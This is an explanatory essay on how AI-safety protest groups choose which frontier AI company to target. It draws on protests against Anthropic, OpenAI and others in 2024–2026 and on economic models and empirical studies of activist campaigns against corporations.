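# Choosing which AI company to target with protest

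## The choice protesters face and what they want from it

Since 2024, groups that want to slow or stop the development of advanced AI have protested at the companies that build it. They have marched from office to office, blocked lobby doors and gone on hunger strike outside the buildings. The groups are small and there are several companies, so organisers have to choose which company to target, and they disagree about the choice.

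Much of the disagreement is about Anthropic, a San Francisco company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals. Holly Elmore founded and runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI. In *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed"), she writes that people ask her, "Why are you attacking Anthropic if there are more evil AI companies?"

Campaigners can answer in three ways. They can accept the premise and target the worst company instead, since its conduct is the most dangerous. They can deliberately target the careful company, on the theory that managers who have publicly said the danger is real will find it harder to dismiss protesters. Or they can oppose every company in the race, which is Elmore's answer. Which option makes sense depends largely on what the protest is meant to achieve, and protesters want quite different things.

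### The companies

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general AI models. Four of them matter most here.

Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, makes the chatbot Claude. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 in the largest public offering ever, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). In its listing paperwork, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules it wrote for itself, more dangerous model capabilities require stronger safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous, and protest organisers have cited the change ever since.

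OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis co-founded and now chairs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Elon Musk heads xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Meta, which owns Facebook, has also been on the route of at least one march.

A safety-branded company is a frontier company that presents itself to the public, staff or investors as more careful than the others. Anthropic is the clearest case, and the phrase comes from its critics. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published around the time of the share offering, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges. The term describes how a company presents itself, so it is useful even to someone who thinks the presentation is honest.

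"The worst company" is harder to define. Elmore notes that other campaigners target Meta and Musk's X over the behaviour of their chatbots, and OpenAI over its audacity and the character of its chief executive. These different complaints lead to different targets. "Laggard" is a narrower term for a company whose published safety practice falls clearly short of its rivals', which an outsider can at least check.

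### The groups and their demands

PauseAI, a non-profit active in more than 14 countries, is the broadest of the groups. It publicly demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development, eventually anchored in a binding international treaty. An earlier version of the proposal, from PauseAI (2024), applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. It would have covered any model with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), any that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and any that its makers expected to outperform GPT-4. An international agency would have had to approve new training runs above a set size. PauseAI wants the pause to be global because of competition. It pickets companies even though its *Theory of Change* states that it does not expect any single company or country to pause alone.

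Stop AI wants more than PauseAI does, and its members take greater legal risks to get it. In its proposal, Stop AI asks governments for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as smarter-than-human AI. By contrast, PauseAI's pause would end once someone had shown how to build such systems safely. Stop AI began in 2024 and comes from Oakland, California. According to UnHerd (2026), people worried about AI safety have traditionally worked from the inside, with laboratories and government, whereas Stop AI chose civil disobedience. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to the Wikipedia article *Stop AI*.

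Stop the AI Race, which Michaël Trazzi organises, makes what looks like a smaller demand. It asks each chief executive to promise that their company will pause building more powerful models if the other leading companies credibly do the same. Sloan, a writer who joined one of its marches, was won over because the protest had an actual objective that somebody could conceivably meet, and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

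The Midas Project, a non-profit led by Tyler Johnston, borrows its method from animal-welfare campaigns. It picks one company, asks it to improve its safety practices, and keeps up the pressure until the company does. Much of the work happens online, by letter and by telephone.

By the autumn of 2026, another prominent demand was an end to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. The worry is that improvements would compound because, as the Institute for Security and Technology explains in its account of the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a system improves its own architecture, training or code, and the improved version then makes the next round of improvements. KQED reported that Anthropic has said on its website that RSI is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

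### Four things a protest can be for

Most protests have more than one purpose, and organisers do not always say which matters most. But the best company to target depends on the purpose.

The simplest thing protesters can want is a concession, a change that a company makes in response to the campaign. The company is then the campaign's target in the strict sense, because the campaign names it and it could end the campaign by granting the demand. The best target for this purpose is a company that can be made to give way, which need not be the most dangerous one. The Midas Project's first campaign, in 2024, was against Cognition, a start-up selling an AI coding agent. Johnston reasoned that larger targets take more effort to win against. Cognition was building risky systems, was well behind on safety, and was too small to ignore a campaign. Animal groups had grown the same way, starting with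 foie gras in local restaurants and working up to eggs at McDonald's. A critic soon objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, so a victory there would leave the makers of those models untouched. Johnston largely agreed and said the group had to start small.

The value of a concession depends on two side effects, spillover and substitution. Spillover is the effect of a campaign against one company on what other companies do. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, suggests that OpenAI would be less set on RSI if Anthropic were too, so a concession by Anthropic would influence both companies. Raemon offers this as a current impression and gives no evidence for it. Substitution reduces the value of a concession, because customers, staff or investment move from the targeted company to rivals that continue the work. Elmore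 fears a version of this if campaigners spare Anthropic, which would then be the last company left. The same concern applies to a campaign against only Anthropic.

A second purpose is to get the company's own staff to press their managers. That requires employees who already share the protesters' worry, so the safety-branded company looks like the natural target. In a post that is largely an appeal of this kind, Raemon tells Anthropic employees that they need a very strong reason to keep doing their day jobs when they could be arguing with their leadership, or asking politicians for laws that would stop Anthropic and everyone else from pursuing RSI. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, joined the protesters on 19 November, but Coxon had already resigned in September.

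But staff at other AI companies are worried too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, citing the intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. An employee could sign that and still think a protest demanding that Anthropic stop by itself was misconceived.

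A third purpose is to attract public attention that leads to law, and here the company may provide little more than a place to gather. Stop AI wants governments to impose a permanent worldwide ban on AGI. OpenAI could not grant that, so it is not strictly the campaign's target when Stop AI's members block its doors. Protests with this purpose need people to be watching, which favours a famous company on a day when it is already in the news, such as Anthropic's first day of trading. The main request of the San Francisco protest, as Raemon gave it, was for government to ban RSI, "and/or" for the companies to stop voluntarily.

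The drawback is that a big news day attracts protesters with different concerns. KQED found people outside Anthropic worried about a financial bubble as well as people worried about uncontrollable AI. In New York, a group named Stop Funding Billionaires blocked the door of the Nasdaq building over the same listing. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* that the group complained that workers' retirement savings would be exposed to losses on AI shares, and that protesters there also objected to the military's use of Claude. A legislator watching the news that evening could have drawn several conclusions about what law the crowds wanted. Trazzi's group had planned a more direct appeal in September, a march past OpenAI and Anthropic to San Francisco's City Hall to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to enforce a pause within the city.

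The last purpose is a pause agreed among the companies. The conditional promise is meant to avoid substitution: each company stops only if its rivals do, so none loses customers to the others. Campaigners seeking this promise target the holdouts, whether careful or reckless. On its page for the march of 21 March 2026, Stop The AI Race (2026) explained that Hassabis had said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause. The marchers therefore went to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask their chief executives, who had not clearly answered, whether they would be too.

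Such a promise is weak because a company gives up little by making it, for the same reason that it is safe to make. Someone also has to judge whether the others have "credibly" stopped. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, complained in July that chief executives were saying what they expected to do without committing to it, and by then the demand covered China as well. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that all four leaders endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, within about nine hours of one another, but they had not agreed on what "slow" meant. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. If that is his real condition, the agreement also needs governments, which a march between offices in San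 Francisco does not reach.

One protester can have several of these purposes at once. Davis (2026) reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, wants the company to stop pursuing RSI and to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Callender has eight conditions in all. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender would end the strike if any one of them were met, and that Anthropic could meet at least one on its own. In remarks to Ferreira (2026), published in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, Callender also talked about the bad press a long strike would bring Anthropic and about going to OpenAI next.

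### Who protested where, 2024 to December 2026

The table lists the main actions against particular companies. Three entries are based on notices that organisers published beforehand: July 2025 (Stop AI, 2025) and July and September 2026 (Trazzi). The London figure is the organisers' own (PauseAI, 2026). The length of the 2025 strike at Anthropic and the turnout for March 2026 come from Futurism. The latest count of Callender's strike comes from *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

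| Date | Company | Who protested | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cognition | The Midas Project | Online campaign |
| 2024–2025 | OpenAI | Stop AI | Door blockades, with arrests |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind | PauseAI | Rally in London |
| 25 July 2025 | OpenAI | Stop AI | Rally in San Francisco |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Michaël Trazzi | Hunger strike |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI | Hunger strike, 30 days |
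| 28 February 2026 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | March in London, more than 300 people |
| 21 March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Stop the AI Race | March in San Francisco, nearly 200 people |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Coalition of 13 groups | March in San Francisco, about 200 expected |
| 17 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Stop the AI Race | March ending at San Francisco City Hall |
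| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic | Opponents of RSI, Stop AI | Rally of over 100 and door blockade, about four arrests |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic (at Nasdaq, New York) | Stop Funding Billionaires | Door blockade, at least four arrests |
| From 23 November 2026 | Anthropic | Elliot Callender | Hunger strike, in its tenth day on 2 December |

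## Economic models of how activists pick a company

Economists use the term "private politics" for attempts to change a company's conduct by pressuring the company itself rather than a legislature or a court. David Baron of Stanford's business school introduced the idea in the early 2000s, and a small literature of formal models followed. The modellers mostly had environmental and labour campaigns in mind, but they assume roughly the situation AI protesters face, in which a group can run only one campaign and several companies are doing what it objects to.

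### Demand, reward and harm

*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) begins with one activist and one company. The company currently does some amount x of what the activist wants, such as safety testing, and doing more would lower its profit. A campaign in the model consists of a demand for a higher amount d, a promised reward r if the company agrees, such as an endorsement, and a threatened harm h if it refuses, such as a boycott. The two sides do not bargain over the offer.

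A company that weighs the offer concedes if

π(d) + r ≥ π(x) − h

where π(d) is its profit at the demanded level and π(x) is its profit now. Put differently, it gives way when the concession costs no more than the reward and the avoided harm together. An activist who wants the most change for the least effort offers just enough to tip the balance.

Some companies refuse whatever the terms. The activist does not know beforehand whether a company is one of them, only the probability, p, that it is responsive. The activist spends resources on the reward only if the company concedes, and on the harm only if it refuses. As p rises, the activist expects to spend less on carrying out a given threat, so it threatens more harm. It also demands more.

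Baron and Diermeier work this through for a simple case. Let γ be the value the activist puts on each unit of improvement and η what each unit costs the company. Let α and β stand for how quickly rewards and harms become expensive to deliver. The best campaign is then

r = γ / (2ηα)

h = pγ / (2ηβ(1 − p))

and the improvement demanded, d − x, is (r + h)/η. To see how much p matters, set the other four quantities to 1. Against a company with a 20% chance of being responsive, the activist threatens harm of 0.125, demands an improvement of 0.625 and can expect a net gain of about 0.06. At 80% the threat is 2, the demand is 2.5 and the expected gain is 1. The company is four times as likely to respond and the campaign is worth sixteen times as much.

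An activist with several possible targets picks the one with the largest expected gain. Other things equal, that means a responsive company that would lose little by conceding but a lot by fighting back, and an issue with strong public support. How badly the company behaves matters only through the value of the improvement the activist could get. The Midas Project's choice of Cognition in 2024 followed much the same logic.

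In the simple case, a company with better current safety practice faces a higher demand, but the improvement over its current practice is the same size, so being careful already doesn't make it a better or worse target. A company that brands itself as safe is more exposed if its managers find protesters harder to dismiss, because that raises p, the campaign's chance of success. The simple case assumes that the activist values every unit of improvement equally. If the first safety measures matter much more than the tenth, a company with weaker practice can be the more attractive target even if a campaign against it is less likely to succeed.

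Companies can also see how activists choose their targets. In an extension of the model, Baron and Diermeier let companies be "hard" or "soft", with soft ones more likely to concede, and let them signal which they are. A company that reveals itself as soft faces a more aggressive campaign, so soft companies have a reason to appear hard. In AI, if protesters target the company whose chief executive has been most candid about the risks, other chief executives may learn to be less candid. Campaigners who value that candour should count this as a drawback.

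One of Baron and Diermeier's explanations for why campaigns are mostly negative is that rewards raise a company's profits and can draw investment into the activity the activist dislikes, whereas harm discourages it. Someone who wants frontier AI development to shrink would have the same reason not to endorse even the most careful company, since an endorsement could help it raise money for that development.

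### Reform in advance

A company can also try to avoid a campaign by improving before anyone demands it. Because campaigns cost money and may fail, an activist will settle for less than the full demand. In the simple case, the activist stays away if the voluntary improvement is at least p/2 of what the campaign would have demanded, where p is the probability that the company is responsive. A company with an even chance of being responsive could therefore avoid a campaign by meeting a quarter of the demand.

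If a company improves and the activist then treats the improvement as the starting point for further demands, the company has gained nothing, and a company that foresees this will not improve in the first place. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Stop the AI Race showed some of the restraint needed to avoid it in March 2026, when it left Google DeepMind off its route after Hassabis's remarks at Davos. By July, a larger coalition was planning a march with Google among its targets. One group can promise to leave a company alone, but it cannot bind other groups to that promise.

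When an activist is considering several companies, each has an incentive to improve just enough that the activist targets another. Baron and Diermeier compare this to an auction in which companies bid reforms to avoid a campaign. All of them reform, and the total change is larger than the activist could have got from one target, which is the most favourable form of spillover. The competition also gives the companies a motive to agree on a common standard instead of outbidding one another.

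*Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron 2016) models activism as a market. Citizens fund moderate or radical activists, who monitor a large population of firms that range from soft to hard. Each firm must decide how far to reform before it knows whether an activist will pick it. To be safe, it must reform enough that an activist who picked it would drop the campaign after examining its practices. Many firms do this even though a campaign is unlikely, so a few activists can influence companies they never approach, an effect Baron calls leverage. The large number of firms also gives each one some protection, because activists cannot campaign against them all.

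One consequence is that the number of campaigns is a poor measure of activism, because as the threat grows, more firms reform in advance and fewer campaigns take place. Another is that some soft firms may face campaigns even after reforming. Activists expect to gain most from soft firms, so these firms would have to reform the most to deter them. Some decide that is too much and reform only partway, to reduce the odds that a campaign would succeed, and accept the risk of facing one. A safety-branded AI company with protesters outside could be in this position, having done more than it would have without the threat but less than the protesters would accept.

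Radical activists choose harder targets than moderates do, and radicals cost firms more to forestall. This may be because people who value change more will accept worse odds of getting it. The AI groups loosely fit this pattern, though two groups are a weak test of it. The Midas Project began by targeting a start-up, while the more radical Stop AI spent its first year or so protesting at OpenAI.

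Some firms ignore activists and maximise profit because no campaign the activists could mount would harm them enough to change their behaviour. Baron points out that activists have reached such firms indirectly, through their suppliers and distributors. For an AI company whose chief executive ignores pickets, the equivalent would be a campaign against a business that sells the company computing power or builds the company's models into its own products. The targeted business would need to have a reputation to lose.

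### Two possible targets

A separate group of models by Jose Miguel Abito, David Besanko and Daniel Diermeier centres on reputation. In their 2014 paper, *Private Politics and Public Interest*, a company earns more profit with a better reputation, but each further improvement adds less. The company can spend money on reducing the harm it does ("private regulation"), which raises the chance that its reputation improves. The activist can campaign, which raises the chance that the company's reputation falls.

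In these models, a company with a damaged reputation does more private regulation (voluntary limits on its own conduct) because it has more to gain from repairing its reputation. A well-regarded company tends to "coast on its reputation", as Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2016) put it in *Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure*. The activist therefore attacks a company's reputation to keep it regulating itself. If there are several companies and the activist's costs depend on its total effort, the activist puts all its effort into the company where a fall in reputation would most increase private regulation.

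Abito and colleagues also distinguish criticism, which wears down a reputation gradually, from confrontation, which can set off a crisis. Activists are most likely to confront companies that give more weight to future profits and companies whose brand depends on good citizenship. The second description fits a safety-branded AI company well. But Abito and colleagues note that confrontation can backfire if a reputation collapses so far that the company expects little return from rebuilding it and puts in less effort. A protester who persuades everyone that Anthropic's safety claims are worthless may also remove the company's commercial reason for making them true.

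According to the same 2014 paper, a campaign would do society the most good when the harm is serious and the company is doing little about it voluntarily but cares intensely about its reputation. In AI, those last two conditions may well apply to different companies, because the company most concerned about its reputation for safety is probably not the one doing the least about the harm.

Abito, Besanko and Diermeier add a second company in a 2019 chapter, *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*. If the two companies are in different industries, the activist is likely to focus on the one with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive to reputational damage. That sensitivity explains why activists so often target a consumer brand when its suppliers are causing the harm.

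If the two firms are in the same industry, the choice depends on what the chapter calls competitive interdependence, roughly how much each firm's fortunes depend on what the other does. When interdependence is weak, as it is where firms sell differentiated products, the activist tends to target the firm predisposed toward more private regulation, such as the more patient firm or the market leader. When it is strong, as in commodities, the activist instead targets the firm predisposed toward less private regulation.

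"Predisposed" refers to underlying characteristics such as patience and market position. A company's advertising and current safety record do not determine whether it is predisposed. The result also does not imply that the less careful firm is more likely to give in.

Substitution between products may explain the reversal, though this is an interpretation of the result, not a derivation. If customers see two products as interchangeable, a campaign against the careful firm partly defeats itself because the customers it drives away go to the careless one. A campaign against the careless firm moves customers to the careful one. When the products differ a lot, fewer customers switch, so the activist can focus on the firm most likely to improve.

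So it matters whether frontier AI models are commodities. They may be at least close to it, because a person can open a different chatbot in a minute and many businesses can switch to another company's model without rebuilding much software. But firms build products and working habits around one model, and the models have different strengths. Boycotts of ChatGPT offer some evidence of how readily users switch. This result gives a campaigner who thinks the models are nearly interchangeable a reason to target the less careful company. The same campaigner might reach a different conclusion about staff if AI researchers care more about which company they work for than customers care about which company's model they use.

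Real people may not choose like the activists in any of these models. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, ran an online experiment about internet privacy with two fictional firms. Adcom already had a basic privacy policy and Tracker had none, but the rules gave both the same incentives from then on. Some participants played a cooperative group that could partner with one firm and so shield it from attack. Others played a confrontational group that campaigned against whichever firm the first group left out. The firms offered reforms to win the partnership.

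If neither group had a favourite, theory implies that each firm should offer reforms worth the reward of partnership plus the harm it avoids. A bigger threat from the confrontational group should therefore help the cooperative group win larger reforms, as it did in the experiment. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. But both groups favoured Adcom. Adcom offered less than Tracker but was still chosen more than half the time in simulated play, and the confrontational players spent less on campaigning against it when they could treat the firms differently.

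Baron and colleagues meant the experiment to calibrate their model, so it is weak evidence about what protesters will do. It does suggest that people naturally raise the question of fairness behind "why are you attacking Anthropic?" even when nothing in the payoffs supports it. It also suggests that activist groups could divide the work, with one working with the more careful company while another campaigns against its rival. Models with a single activist leave out this possibility.

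### Adding spillover and substitution

Spillover can happen because rivals match a concession another company has made, or because they fear a campaign of their own. *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks* (Amer and Bonardi, 2023) examines the second possibility. Managers who see activists attack another company in their industry know that reform would soften the damage if they were next, but would also make their company more visible and a more attractive target. Amer and Bonardi predict that only companies in the middle of their industry's range will respond, and data on 350 large British firms supported this prediction. If it holds for AI, a campaign against Anthropic could lead a middling rival to reform but leave the laggard unchanged, though there are so few frontier companies that there may not be many in the middle.

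None of these models contains everything a campaigner would want to weigh, but the parts can go into one sum:

value = chance of concession × (direct benefit + spillover) ± effect of substitution − cost

The figures in the table are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary. The careful company is more likely to concede, and its rivals are assumed to pay more attention if it does. The racing company, which is pushing ahead hardest, has more to fix.

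| | Careful company | Racing company | Careful company, weaker spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of concession | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Direct benefit | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Spillover | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Substitution | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Cost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The sum is 0.20 × (4 + 6) − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9 for the careful company and 0.05 × (10 + 2) + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7 for the racing company. The substitution term is negative for the careful company because customers who leave it go to worse companies, and the reverse is true for the racing company. On these figures the careful company is a slightly better target. If its spillover is 2 instead of 6, its value falls to 0.1 and the racing company becomes the better target.

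The choice reverses if spillover falls below 5. It also reverses if spillover stays at 6 and the careful company's chance of conceding drops from 20% to just under 18%. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within two percentage points. Two campaigners could agree about how dangerous each company is and still target different companies because they disagree about spillover. They have little more than impressions like Raemon's to base their spillover estimates on.

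Even if the racing company had no chance of conceding, the campaign against it would still score 0.1 because it drives customers elsewhere. A boycott can therefore make sense against a company that will never concede, provided customers do leave and have a better company to switch to.

Substitution is outside the brackets because customers may leave even during a campaign that fails. If the careful company concedes by stopping work and its rivals carry on, they pick up the business it gives up, and this further loss would belong inside the brackets. If activists demand that the company stop alone, the loss could be larger than the direct benefit. A conditional pause is meant to avoid it.

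### Where AI companies fit badly

The biggest problem is the size of the demand. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company concedes when conceding costs no more than the reward activists offer plus the harm they threaten. A demand that a fast-food chain change its egg supplier can meet that condition. But an AI company that agreed to stop building more powerful models would give up much of what its investors are paying for, and a few hundred marchers cannot threaten that much harm. Under the model, activists would do better to ask for less, such as a conditional pause.

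In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company that can fight a campaign will do so if it expects the activist to return with a bigger demand after winning. If the activist can credibly promise not to, a responsive company concedes at once. It is hard to see how Stop AI could make that promise to OpenAI, or Elmore to Anthropic. Groups with narrower aims are in a better position to make it, as long as the company can tell them apart from the other protesters.

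In Abito and colleagues' account, a damaged reputation can drive away customers and also make it harder to recruit talent or raise capital. For a frontier AI company, problems with recruiting and funding may matter more than lost subscriptions. But investors can push for or against a concession. A shareholder who dislikes bad publicity may dislike a promise to stop developing the product even more, and pressure from such investors makes a concession less likely.

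Staff fit these models even less well. The models treat a company as a single decision-maker that maximises profit, and employees appear only as people whom a bad reputation might put off. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, however, were trying to change policy while still employed. Protesters who hope to influence Anthropic's staff are counting on disagreement inside the company, which the models leave out. The models also omit a risk specific to this tactic, that a protest could persuade the most worried researchers to resign, leaving managers with fewer people arguing for caution.

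Leverage and safety in numbers both arise in Baron's model because firms outnumber activists. Activist groups may outnumber firms in frontier AI, where 13 groups joined forces in July 2026 to march on three companies. A company in that position can expect a campaign, but it needs to know whether any reform short of stopping would end it. The groups would give different answers.

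## What studies of past corporate campaigns found

To use the formal models, a campaigner has to find out how likely each company is to concede and how much of a concession its rivals would copy. Sociologists and management researchers have looked for answers in past campaigns, mainly boycotts of large American companies between 1990 and 2009. The activists in those campaigns wanted things like a withdrawn advertisement or a reopened factory. Hardly any wanted a company to give up its main line of work, so the results apply only partly to AI.

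### Which companies activists target

In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue that activists target both companies that have given way before and companies that always refuse, and mostly leave those in between alone. Another win should be easier at a company that has already given way, and it is easier to get people angry about one that always refuses. They tested this by tracking activists' dealings with 300 large firms over fifteen years.

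The same three researchers had sorted companies this way before. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, drew 300 firms at random from those that had appeared in the Fortune 500 between 1993 and 2009. They judged how receptive each one was by its answers to shareholder proposals on social issues. A company can agree to a proposal, in which case the shareholders withdraw it. It can let the proposal go to a vote. Or it can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot. Let P be the number of proposals a company agreed to, N the number it challenged and V the total it received. A company that agreed more often than it challenged scores

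(P² − PN) / V²

and one that challenged more often scores (PN − N²) / V². An even split scores zero. The scale runs from −1, for a company that challenged everything, to 1, for a company that agreed to everything. A company that received four proposals, agreed to two, put one to a vote and challenged one would score 0.125, which counts as slightly receptive.

Neutral companies, those that scored zero, faced the fewest boycotts and proposals, and resistant companies faced the most. But the neutral companies were also the smallest, least admired and least covered in the press, while the resistant ones were larger and more newsworthy than the receptive ones. The comparison doesn't adjust for these differences, so some of the pattern may arise only because activists target famous companies, and famous companies have the resources to fight.

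King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, used data on boycotts and found that a responsible image makes a company more likely to be boycotted. They argue that a company looks worse when it falls short of expectations it has raised, and that activists get more publicity from a well-regarded target. In a side analysis in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) similarly found that boycotted companies tended to rank higher in *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies than the 500 largest public companies in the United States.

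Sharon Gilad, who reviewed an earlier version of King and McDonnell's chapter in 2013 for Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, explained that they counted a company's announcements about social responsibility in the six months before a boycott. Those announcements may not reflect what the company actually did. Gilad found the result troubling because irresponsible companies would escape pressure while responsible ones attracted more of it, unless activists recognized when announcements were misleading. The 2015 work by McDonnell and colleagues gives some support to the possibility that activists did recognize this. They found no significant difference in a rating agency's social performance scores between resistant, neutral and receptive companies, even though activists treated the three groups differently.

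So activists may be drawn to companies that talk about responsibility, whatever those companies do about it. Such talk is roughly what defines a safety-branded company, and the protests at Anthropic look fairly ordinary given that activists have long targeted companies with a virtuous image. In the online experiment by Baron and colleagues, by contrast, participants were more lenient toward the firm that already had a privacy policy, possibly because they had nothing to gain from publicity, though the experimenters did not test this explanation.

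A campaigner can't tell from these studies which company to choose, because they record which companies activists targeted, and activists can be wrong about where they will do the most good.

### Which companies give way

McDonnell and colleagues (2015) used a sample of 210 boycotts reported by newspapers and newswires, of which 22.4% ended in a concession. In an earlier sample of King's, 25% did. Those rates are high for groups with little money, but they cover only boycotts that made the news. Coverage seems to help boycotts succeed, so the rate for all boycotts is probably lower.

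*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) used newspaper reports of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 to study why some companies concede and others don't. Companies conceded more often when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation and sales had already been falling. Sales lost during the boycott seem to matter much less than one would expect. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, which also reports that press coverage helps a boycott more than petition signatures do.

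This evidence suggests that a company is most likely to make concessions when its reputation has just declined. An AI company with a secure reputation for safety would therefore be a poor target, but a better one if that reputation were damaged. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause may have hurt its standing among people who follow AI safety, though it is less clear that customers noticed.

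King's 2011 study separates the two ways a boycott can hurt a company. It covers 133 boycotts from 1990 to 2005, which named 189 companies, 177 of them with enough data to analyse. King used each company's past relationship to the wider market to estimate how its share price would have moved without the boycott. He then measured how far the price departed from that estimate on the day of the announcement and the day after. He also counted further articles about the boycott in five national newspapers over the next six months.

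On average, share prices fell 0.46% below what King expected. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, and the full statistical model explained only about a fifth of the variation. Companies near the top of the *Fortune* list did about 2.6 percentage points better than unranked companies, apparently because investors gave them the benefit of the doubt. A few of these top companies may have gained.

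King writes that newspapers gave the most admired companies further coverage at 4.4 times the rate of unranked ones, although his reported coefficient implies a figure closer to 3.7. The average boycotted company got less than one further article, so either figure is a multiple of a small number. Share prices fell more on each new day of reporting when more articles had already appeared. An increase in earlier coverage from the average to the maximum was associated with a 2.77% fall in the price.

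Admired companies are therefore better targets for activists who want attention. But the first announcement is unlikely to frighten investors, so activists who want to do that will probably have to keep the story in the news for some time.

Boycotts led by groups with thousands of members also received more than ten times as much further coverage as boycotts led by informal groups, and those led by groups with 50 to 399 members received about four times as much. A public demonstration roughly doubled further coverage but had no detectable effect on the share price. These figures come from the age of printed newspapers, whereas an AI protest today can reach people without the *Wall Street Journal*, and chief executives may respond to posts that no newspaper picks up.

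A company's resistance can also change over time. Activists accused Nike of using sweatshop labour from the 1970s to the 1990s, and for most of that time it refused to change. After protests at more than 40 universities with Nike contracts, the company adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999 and then audited them over 600 times in five years. In 2001 it began publishing a social responsibility report and set up a board committee on the subject.

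McDonnell and colleagues found that this was a common sequence. Companies that faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals were more likely to start publishing a report or to create such a committee. To test whether this mattered, the researchers paired 121 companies that took one of these steps with similar companies that did not, and compared how each pair answered shareholder proposals before and afterwards. The companies that had taken the step became more receptive than their counterparts and remained so up to four years later. The researchers argue that this is because a report gives outsiders something to hold the company to, while a committee makes particular directors responsible for the issue.

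Part of the gap arose because the comparison companies became less receptive over the same period. The companies that adopted reports and committees became more willing to agree to activists' proposals, but their social responsibility ratings did not improve relative to the others. Agreeing to more proposals may or may not have changed what they did in their factories.

A safety policy such as Anthropic's RSP could work in the same way. Protest organisers can cite the dropped commitment to pause only because Anthropic had written it down. If a company has published little policy, a safety policy may be a worthwhile first demand, even if it is weak, because later campaigners can use it. This is a reason to spend some effort on a company that will refuse everything else for now. This reasoning depends on having years to wait, which many AI protesters do not think they have.

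### Whether other companies follow

Raemon's case for protesting at Anthropic relied on spillover to OpenAI. *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford, 2008) gives a reason to doubt this. It studied how benefits for employees' domestic partners, including same-sex partners, spread among Fortune 500 companies. Other companies were more likely to copy the change when a company known for resisting activists had made it. The title refers to the idea that Nixon could open relations with communist China because nobody suspected him of being soft on communism.

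The same reasoning applies to AI. Rivals can attribute a new practice to a company's politics if the company is known for listening to activists, but if it usually ignores them, rivals have to consider that the practice might make business sense. If Anthropic promised not to pursue RSI, executives elsewhere could say that Anthropic had always been nervous, but they would find it harder to say that about xAI if it made the same promise.

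In the illustrative calculation that compared a careful company with a racing one, swapping the two spillover figures lowers the careful company's value from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises the racing company's from 0.7 to 0.9. The numbers are still invented, but this study is evidence against the original assumption that rivals would pay more attention to a concession by the careful company.

Using the result this way has two problems. First, Briscoe and Safford's argument is about how stubborn a company is with protesters, and a company that is careful about its product can still be stubborn with them. Anthropic has made few if any public concessions to street protest, so its rivals might not see it as soft. The second problem is competition. A company that offers partner benefits loses very little if its rivals don't, and may gain some recruits, but a company that stops training more powerful models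 gives its rivals a chance to take its customers. Those rivals might copy a new safety test and still treat a pause as an opportunity.

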